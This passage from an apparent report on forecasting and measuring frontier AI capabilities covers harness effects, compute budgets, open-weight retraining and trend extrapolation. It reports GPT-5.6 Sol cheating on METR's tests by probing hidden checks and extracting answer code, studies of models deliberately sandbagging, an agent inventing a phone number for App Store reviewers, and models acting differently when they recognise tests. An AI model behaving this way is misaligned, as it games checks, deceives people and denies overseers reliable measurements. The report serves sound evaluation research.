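Both findings could be correct. An agent that usually fails at a day's work on its own may still save hours for a researcher who corrects it along the way. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. This suggests they find the agents valuable, although METR's first trial gives reason to be cautious about users' own estimates. The AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than time horizons in its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026),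 the group explains that it has a clearer idea of what uplift would accompany fully automated coding, though time horizons are easier to measure.

### Whether test scores are underestimated and practical effects overestimated

If forecasters always underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated usefulness, assessors could correct for both errors. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describing a similar pattern, in which models become impressive as fast as optimists about progress expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect.

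Early forecasts mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the 2025 forecasts had more mixed results. In Steinhardt's first contest and the XPT, seven of eight AI results were better than the central forecast. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, two of the five benchmark results were clearly above the median forecast, one was below it and two were almost exactly on it. AI 2027 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or the 2025 survey may have attracted people who expected faster progress. Within that survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected them later.

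Forecasters of AI's practical effects overestimated public concern, OpenAI's valuation and the speed of METR's programmers. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, even though the survey's participants were unusually enthusiastic about AI. They also underestimated the chance of a higher biological risk rating. If anything, people have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, while measured gains in their work came later. These are too few cases to justify subtracting a standard amount from every forecast of practical impact.

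The choice of questions also affects forecasters' track record. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that models cannot yet do, and the best score on a benchmark can only rise, so forecasts have more room to be too low than too high. Companies also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, while nobody has a comparable way to train for outcomes such as public concern or a programmer's working day.

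Small differences in a question's rules can change the result. Steinhardt's MATH question did not allow calculators. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, compared with the official record of 69.6%. The lower figure better measures mathematical reasoning, but the higher one is more relevant to an assessor worried about misuse, because an attacker can use any tool.

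The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 made between 2018 and 2025. The tally doesn't show how bold the predictions were, so it's hard to judge whether a 48% hit rate is good. Grades from outsiders can also be hard to interpret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track and one clearly wrong, with the other four still open or too early to judge.

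Hindsight can make almost any result look predictable. In May 2025 an Epoch AI analyst expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at or below graduate level. The highest score at the end of the year was 40.7%. If models had reached 75%, his reasoning would have looked like a warning that the other forecasters had ignored.

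An assessor choosing a pessimistic figure needs to know how often results fall outside forecasters' ranges more than whether their medians were right. About a third of the AI Digest participants gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. On revenue, only 58% did. The Hypermind forecasters' ranges for 2022 did not contain the results on either MATH or MMLU. Forecasters' ranges have therefore been fairly reliable for benchmarks with a recent record of improvement, but much less reliable for new benchmarks and revenue.

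## How much capability a test misses

The forecasters in these contests were predicting published scores, which depend partly on how the testers ran the model. Researchers can measure this effect by testing the same model twice with different amounts of help. The gaps they have found range from a fraction of a percentage point to 95 points, so an assessor cannot correct a score without knowing what kind of help the model lacked.

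### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that humans needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

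The lower score came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the game record with a summary when the record grows too long.

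OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why these features matter. In the official harness, the older GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each turn. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness discarded the oldest of them once they passed 175,000 characters in total. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also wrote only a sixth as many tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own test of Astra.

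ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

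The two headline figures come from different effort levels, so the gap between them does not quite isolate the effect of the harness. Changing only the harness added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. An assessor who tested Astra at low effort and corrected the result by adding the 36 points would have estimated 53% for a model that could reach 98%. The better harness was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, so a tester could have spent more and still underestimated the model's capability.

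ARC Prize considers the Standard figure the right one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures what Astra can do with features that OpenAI built for it and also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. An assessor who wants to know what customers will be able to do with the model should start from this higher figure. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare it with people who had no such tools. The joint performance is the relevant figure for an assessor of misuse, as with the MATH score of the model that could run code.

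Many reports confused the two harnesses and misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

### How much a larger budget adds

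A tester can also let the model work for longer. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger budgets than testers usually allow. Each model made ten attempts at every task, could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and used compaction to keep working after its context window filled up. The average gains over the usual budget varied widely.

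| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
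| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on software were small partly because software tests already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, though, a budget more than 600 times the usual one produced almost no improvement. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

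Telling a model whether its answer is right can replace the model's own checking. McFadyen and colleagues gave the model this feedback after each answer in half of the attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. Which condition is more realistic depends on the user. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while a novice following a biology protocol may not learn for weeks that one step was wrong.

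The study also counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. A user who did not know the solution would have to guess which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any right answer suits a pessimistic estimate of what someone could extract from a model, but it overstates what an ordinary user would get.

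Token budgets had their largest effect on AISI's hacking tasks. The best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Models needed budgets above 10 million tokens to solve around 8% of the tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

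AISI explains this by the amount of work involved. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, those that took people longer also took models more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the ones an assessor worries about most, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that couldn't do the task at all.

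An attacker would have little trouble affording these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and that the most expensive cost under $60. Testing is expensive only because testers need many tasks and several runs of each. The 14-hour figure therefore belongs in the central estimate for hacking, and a worst-case estimate should allow for an attacker who spends much more.

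Assessors also can't measure the gap once and apply it to every later model, because an allowance based on last year's models would be too small for this year's. On AISI's hacking tasks, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. When AISI measured time horizons at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. If a horizon appeared to double every four months with the small budget, it would double every two and a half months on the steeper trend. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. AISI also noted in its earlier work that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

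The most useful check is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. A score that stops rising is better evidence of a limit, but the harness may be causing it. The models could use such large budgets because compaction let them keep track of what they had done. The measured gain therefore comes from the larger budget and compaction together, and adding a separate allowance for compaction would count part of it twice.

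### Retraining a model as a misuser would

Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined misuser could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking competitions.

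On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

The retraining did little to improve hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model at length on these general skills. Three other methods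 each added at most four points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the browser and the removal of refusals. A large part of that gap therefore came from the model's propensity to refuse. A developer who tests only the released version of an open-weight model can record a score of zero because the model refuses, even though anyone with moderate skill could remove the refusals.

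The study also estimated that someone would need about 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to succeed at least once on 75% of them. That many tries might be practical for a person searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer, but it would deter someone attacking a live system, where any failed attempt may alert the defenders.

The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights. Like the American nuclear rules of 1988, the approach combines a severe scenario with a realistic measurement of the outcome.

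The researchers acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data were limited, their harness was simple, and they did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. METR (2025) reviewed the methods in advance and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It had also excluded attackers with more resources than the study assumed and anyone who built on those attackers' work, such as users of a model that a biology company had retrained and published.

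METR's remaining concern was about OpenAI's internal thresholds for "High" capability in biology, which OpenAI told METR it had but did not reveal. Outsiders can see how hard OpenAI tried to raise the score, but they cannot calculate the safety margin without knowing what score would have been too high.

### Different testers and outdated models

Two competent organisations can get very different scores from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where the starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic measured 0.24 for its next model, Sonnet 3.7, so the gap between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the improvement Anthropic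 found between the two models.

Some of Stein-Perlman's other cases are more extreme. When outside researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a research score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large the gap can be but give little evidence of its usual size. He thinks Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities was correct, but that its test could not have supported that conclusion.

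Published research has a related problem, since many researchers test models that are no longer the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 studies of language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 that met their criteria. They used Epoch AI's capability index to compare each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median study was 10.45 points behind. If five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, as in Naam's comparison, that is roughly a fourfold difference in time horizon.

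The size of this lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers the audit checked in full gave the date of their tests, and the audit had to estimate the other dates. Among 746 studies that stated a date and used a model with a known index score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Researchers who state their test dates may be more careful than most, but the difference between this median and the headline figure is large enough to treat the headline figure with caution.

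The audit also found that readers often cannot tell how much elicitation a study used. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular model. A study reporting that AI fails at medical diagnosis may therefore have tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

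Gringras and Salahshoor caution that distance from the best model is not distance from the truth, since a better model might have failed as well. They illustrate how weaknesses in testing could accumulate by multiplying them. If nine separate choices each retain 90% of a model's performance, only 39% remains. The same kind of multiplication made the cautious cancer estimates so extreme, and it has the same weakness here, because the choices interact. For example, Astra's reasoning setting made a great difference in one harness and hardly any in the other.

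### When a score is too high

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on an answer because the model cheated so often. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, Sol exploited weaknesses in the test environment to learn about the hidden checks on its work, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

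| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The resulting horizon of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This method implies that Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Counting the cheating as success makes the opposite assumption and gives a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

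The three figures reflect different ways of scoring the test, so an assessor who took 270 hours as the pessimistic value would be confusing uncertainty about scoring with uncertainty about the model. The true figure could be below even 11.3 hours, since METR may have overlooked some of the cheating. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

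METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer prompts might produce a more useful measurement. Sol's cheating is weak evidence of whether it can do a long software project, but finding ways around a test's rules shows some skill at exploiting flaws, which matters when assessing hacking risk.

Tests can overstate ability without any cheating. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that developers can train models to do well at any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, leak into training data. Real work is also messier than a simulation. Simple faults in a test can also inflate scores. OpenAI had to retest all the models after finding that an earlier version of its test on laboratory protocols had overestimated performance.

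The same paper gives reasons why benchmarks understate ability. An agent may fail because a website checks whether its visitors are human, or because a service limits how many requests it can send. A person could clear such obstacles in a minute, but not across hundreds of automated tests. Testers also keep budgets low because they pay for every run, while a single ambitious experiment can cost thousands of dollars. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

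Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents a few long, realistic tasks, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and closely reading the records of what the agents did. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where some login details were, and it made up a phone number to give Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

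This shows that such an agent can publish an app, and that App Store operators should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. One success does not show how often the agent would succeed. If people step in during a trial, the agent can also look more independent than it is. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the best result together with the success rate for a given amount of money or number of attempts. An assessor could then use the best result in a pessimistic estimate and the success rate in an estimate of ordinary use.

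### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In the comparisons so far, nobody knew the model's true ability, so even an improved score might have been far below it. Researchers have avoided this problem by training models to underperform deliberately. Because they know what each model can do, they can see how much of that ability a tester recovers.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues experimented with "password-locked" models, which showed certain abilities only when given a password. Testers without the password could often recover the full ability by training the model on a few good examples of the task, and this sometimes unlocked other abilities too. When testers had no examples but could grade the model's answers, training on the grades still often worked. Training was less reliable without good examples, which may be hard to produce if the hidden ability exceeds that of the people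 writing them.

The Elicitation Game, a 2025 study, tested models whose abilities were harder to recover. Better prompts recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training did. A tester who had used only prompts would have concluded that the model could not write the code.

In AISI's auditing games, also from 2025, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify which ones did but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A jump in the score after a little training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate in either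 case.

These results favour retraining over prompting when testers have the necessary access. They are less reassuring about a model that hides an ability strategically without being trained to, since people had trained all of these models to underperform, and retraining might work differently on such a model.

### When failure can support an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart said a test gives an upper bound on a model's abilities only if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing them out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers as stand-ins for the attackers and compares the two groups' labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If such a team cannot get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists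 are unlikely to.

The team must also have at least as much computing power and as many attempts as the attackers. A model with a 45% chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. After 300 straight failures, the same one-in-twenty standard puts the highest plausible success rate at about 1%. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because someone who can make 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. Testers therefore have to account for how many attempts an attacker could make.

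This advantage can disappear over time, because the argument in Redwood Research's essay applies only while the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed. Later users may have better harnesses and training methods than the testers did, and an improvement can be as simple as the two settings that tripled Sol's score. A developer that keeps the weights on its own secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and restrict the model if the results become worrying. A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict the model later, so its testers would have to outdo everyone who will ever work on it. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine learning community.

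A tester has an advantage over users only if it can do things they cannot. When customers can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch off refusals, train directly on the dangerous task, read the model's private reasoning and tell the model when it has succeeded. Most customers can do few of these things. Once the weights are public, attackers can do all of them, and the developer's remaining advantages are expertise, data and money.

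When the worry is that the model might act on its own, testers also have to outdo the model, which may deliberately underperform. Redwood Research proposes retraining it on dangerous tasks to remove any underperformance, and names two conditions for this to work. One is that a model that would hold back on the test must also hold back on some of the training tasks, or the training will not correct the behaviour. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for the final test. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the final test, it will look incapable of it.

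The training must also reward the model for doing its best, so human graders have to recognise good work. It helps that they can spend a week judging what an agent did in five minutes. But models may do best with methods that people would not think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. If the model's best work is beyond what the graders can judge, training may teach it to exploit their mistakes while some of its ability stays hidden.

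Redwood Research's essay suggested that a developer could skip this retraining by showing that the model was incapable of strategic sandbagging, which its author thought was true of models at the time. That argument is harder to make now that METR has seen GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

Elicitation does not have to be perfect if the safety margin covers what it probably missed. By this standard, OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss gave a reasonable upper estimate of what an attacker with a similar budget could have done with the model in August 2025. That estimate does not cover what someone might do with the same weights using the training methods of a few years later.

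## Predicting models and behaviours that nobody has tested

Better elicitation helps only if testers can run the model and the behaviour appears during the test. Otherwise, assessors have to extrapolate. They can extend a trend in test scores to an unseen model, infer abilities from how well a model predicts text, or calculate how often a behaviour might still occur after a test has failed to find it. Epoch AI's trend line for its capability index and the "rule of three" for rare events each give a range that an assessor could use for a pessimistic estimate, provided their assumptions hold. The other methods give only a central estimate.

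### Adding the delay to the trend

Suppose a company has just released its best model, and that it usually takes four months to get a finished model ready for release. The company has then had four months to build something better. An outsider can estimate the level of that unseen model as

last known level + rate of progress × delay.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. With a four-month delay, the unseen model should be about 5 points ahead. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, which implies that OpenAI's best unseen model was then at about 172. A time horizon grows by doubling, so the assessor multiplies instead of adding. If horizons double every four months and the public model's is 16 hours, the unseen model's is about 32 hours. The two estimates agree, because each doubling has come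 with a rise of about 5 points. An assessor who makes the estimate two months after the release should add those two months to the delay.

Outsiders seldom know the delay or the current pace exactly. The table shows how much each matters, assuming the usual pace is 15 points a year and a four-month doubling time.

| Delay | Usual pace | Twice the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 points, horizon × 1.4 | 5 points, horizon × 2 |
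| 4 months | 5 points, horizon × 2 | 10 points, horizon × 4 |
| 8 months | 10 points, horizon × 4 | 20 points, horizon × 16 |

A doubled pace is a realistic possibility, since METR estimated roughly that pace for Anthropic. But an assessor who assumes both a long delay and a doubled pace is combining cautious values, as the American cancer regulators did.

The same formula can turn a difference in capability into a delay. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind on the short tasks and seven months behind on the longer attacks, so even a measured delay depends on which skill is tested.

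### The range around the line

Epoch AI has published a 90% prediction interval for its index. Its analysts fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. They refitted it 500 times on resampled scores, to allow for error in the index, and then added the scatter of individual models around the line. For 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the line gave a score of 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is within the interval. This only weakly supports the method, because an interval that was much too wide would also have contained that score.

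For 1 January 2027, the line is at 170.0 and the interval is 166.2 to 176.4. In September, an assessor could have used these figures for a model that already existed but would not be released until January, with 170 as the central estimate and about 176, the 95th percentile, as the pessimistic one. The pessimistic estimate corresponds to a time horizon 2.4 times as long as the central one. The central estimate is two points lower than the 172 calculated from Astra's own score because Astra was above the line. Some of that lead may have been luck, which the next model might not have.

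The interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the delay or for a change in the trend. If the pace suddenly doubled, a typical new record would stay inside the interval for about half a year, so an assessor could not expect to detect the change quickly from the index. From October 2025 to June 2026 the record rose by 12.2 points, or about 18 points a year. That might be an acceleration, but the scores of the first and last models in that period are each uncertain by roughly two or three points.

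Progress can also look slower than it is, because records come in steps. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no other model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. Someone who looked only at those two months, a few weeks before Astra came out, would have concluded that progress had stopped.

### Trends that ran low

Trends in AI capabilities have changed before. According to Epoch AI's figures, the index was rising by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. A forecast that assumed this rate would continue would have been about 7 points too low a year later, which is equivalent to more than one doubling of the time horizon.

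Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point, measured the prediction error over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one that started higher and rose more steeply for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

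The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so an assessor in August could not have drawn the second line. The backtest is therefore better evidence of how progress happened than of how well anyone could have forecast the break. Several accelerating curves also predicted almost as well on each measure. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate, and curves that nearly agree over six months can differ greatly over two years.

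The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. An assessor should therefore hesitate to apply the faster rate to areas such as biology or persuasion.

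AISI also revised its estimate of the trend in hacking within months. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the UK government published this figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

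Over a four-month delay, AISI's two rates differ only modestly: the eight-month rate gives a factor of 1.4 and the 4.7-month rate gives 1.8. Over a year, they give 2.8 and 5.9. Extrapolation is therefore much safer for estimating what a company already has than for planning a year ahead.

AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range measures only how sensitive the fitted line is to past data, so it is not a prediction interval. The next two models were well above the line. AISI wrote that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

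The new models also reached the limits of the test. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a small token budget, so it is largely unclear from its score how much longer the tasks could be before it failed. A later version of the same model then succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The "last known level" in the delay formula can therefore go out of date without any new release.

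The forecast also depends on the trend's start date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate series from the firm Lyptus Research, in which hacking ability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Extended by a year, the longer trend gives a 2.3-fold increase and the recent one a 4.3-fold increase. The recent trend seems the better guide after a clear break, though it is based on fewer models.

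### Converting one score into another

Assessors sometimes estimate a model's score on one measure from its score on another. Before METR published a time horizon for Mythos Preview, the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated it from Anthropic's version of the capability index. On that index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. METR's results had tracked the index fairly well, so Todd expected a horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%.

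METR later put the 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", which neither confirms nor refutes the first figure. The Forecasting Research Institute put the 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half of what Todd expected. That error of one doubling equals about four months of progress, as long as the whole delay in the earlier example. Todd had warned that a single model might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, and that it might have increased its training budget by an amount it could not repeat.

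Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how much public data exists for conversions of this sort. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but found gaps in the records. Of the 62 models he selected, only seven had both an estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon, so an outsider trying to predict a model's time horizon from a company's computing power has seven examples to learn from, none of them recent. All 35 open-weight models had a compute figure but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 lacked a compute figure, including every one from 2026.

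Trends are also harder to measure when a test changes. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its time-horizon test. When one model's horizon was ten times another's on the old version, the ratio on the new one averaged about 16. Joining the two series end to end would therefore distort the growth rate. The factor of 16 is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from about 10.5 to 25.

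Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, or 73%, came from METR's programme. If METR's tasks share a flaw, it will affect most of those results, and adding more results from METR will make the trend look more certain without making it more accurate. Costa chose the collection himself for one purpose, so these percentages don't describe the whole field. He argues that a forecast should specify which test and version it refers to, not that forecasting is impossible.

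### Predicting from pretraining loss

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers measure how well it predicts with log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. They give the model text it did not see in training, note the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

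In November 2026 OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that disclosed the company's figures. He argued that this one measure has tracked the growth of general ability for years, while ordinary benchmarks keep getting too easy. The probabilities in this table are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that appeared |
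|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the models began solving them one after another. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which values of the loss. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and suspects that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer might therefore predict its next model's loss quite accurately and still be unable to estimate the probability that the model will have a particular ability.

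He also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so the scores assessors need to extrapolate capability trends could become less reliable as models improve.

Pachocki named four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason step by step. Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30.

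Leaving out later training has already mattered a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index, which corresponds to about five doublings of the time horizon. An assessor who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to earlier investments in research and computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

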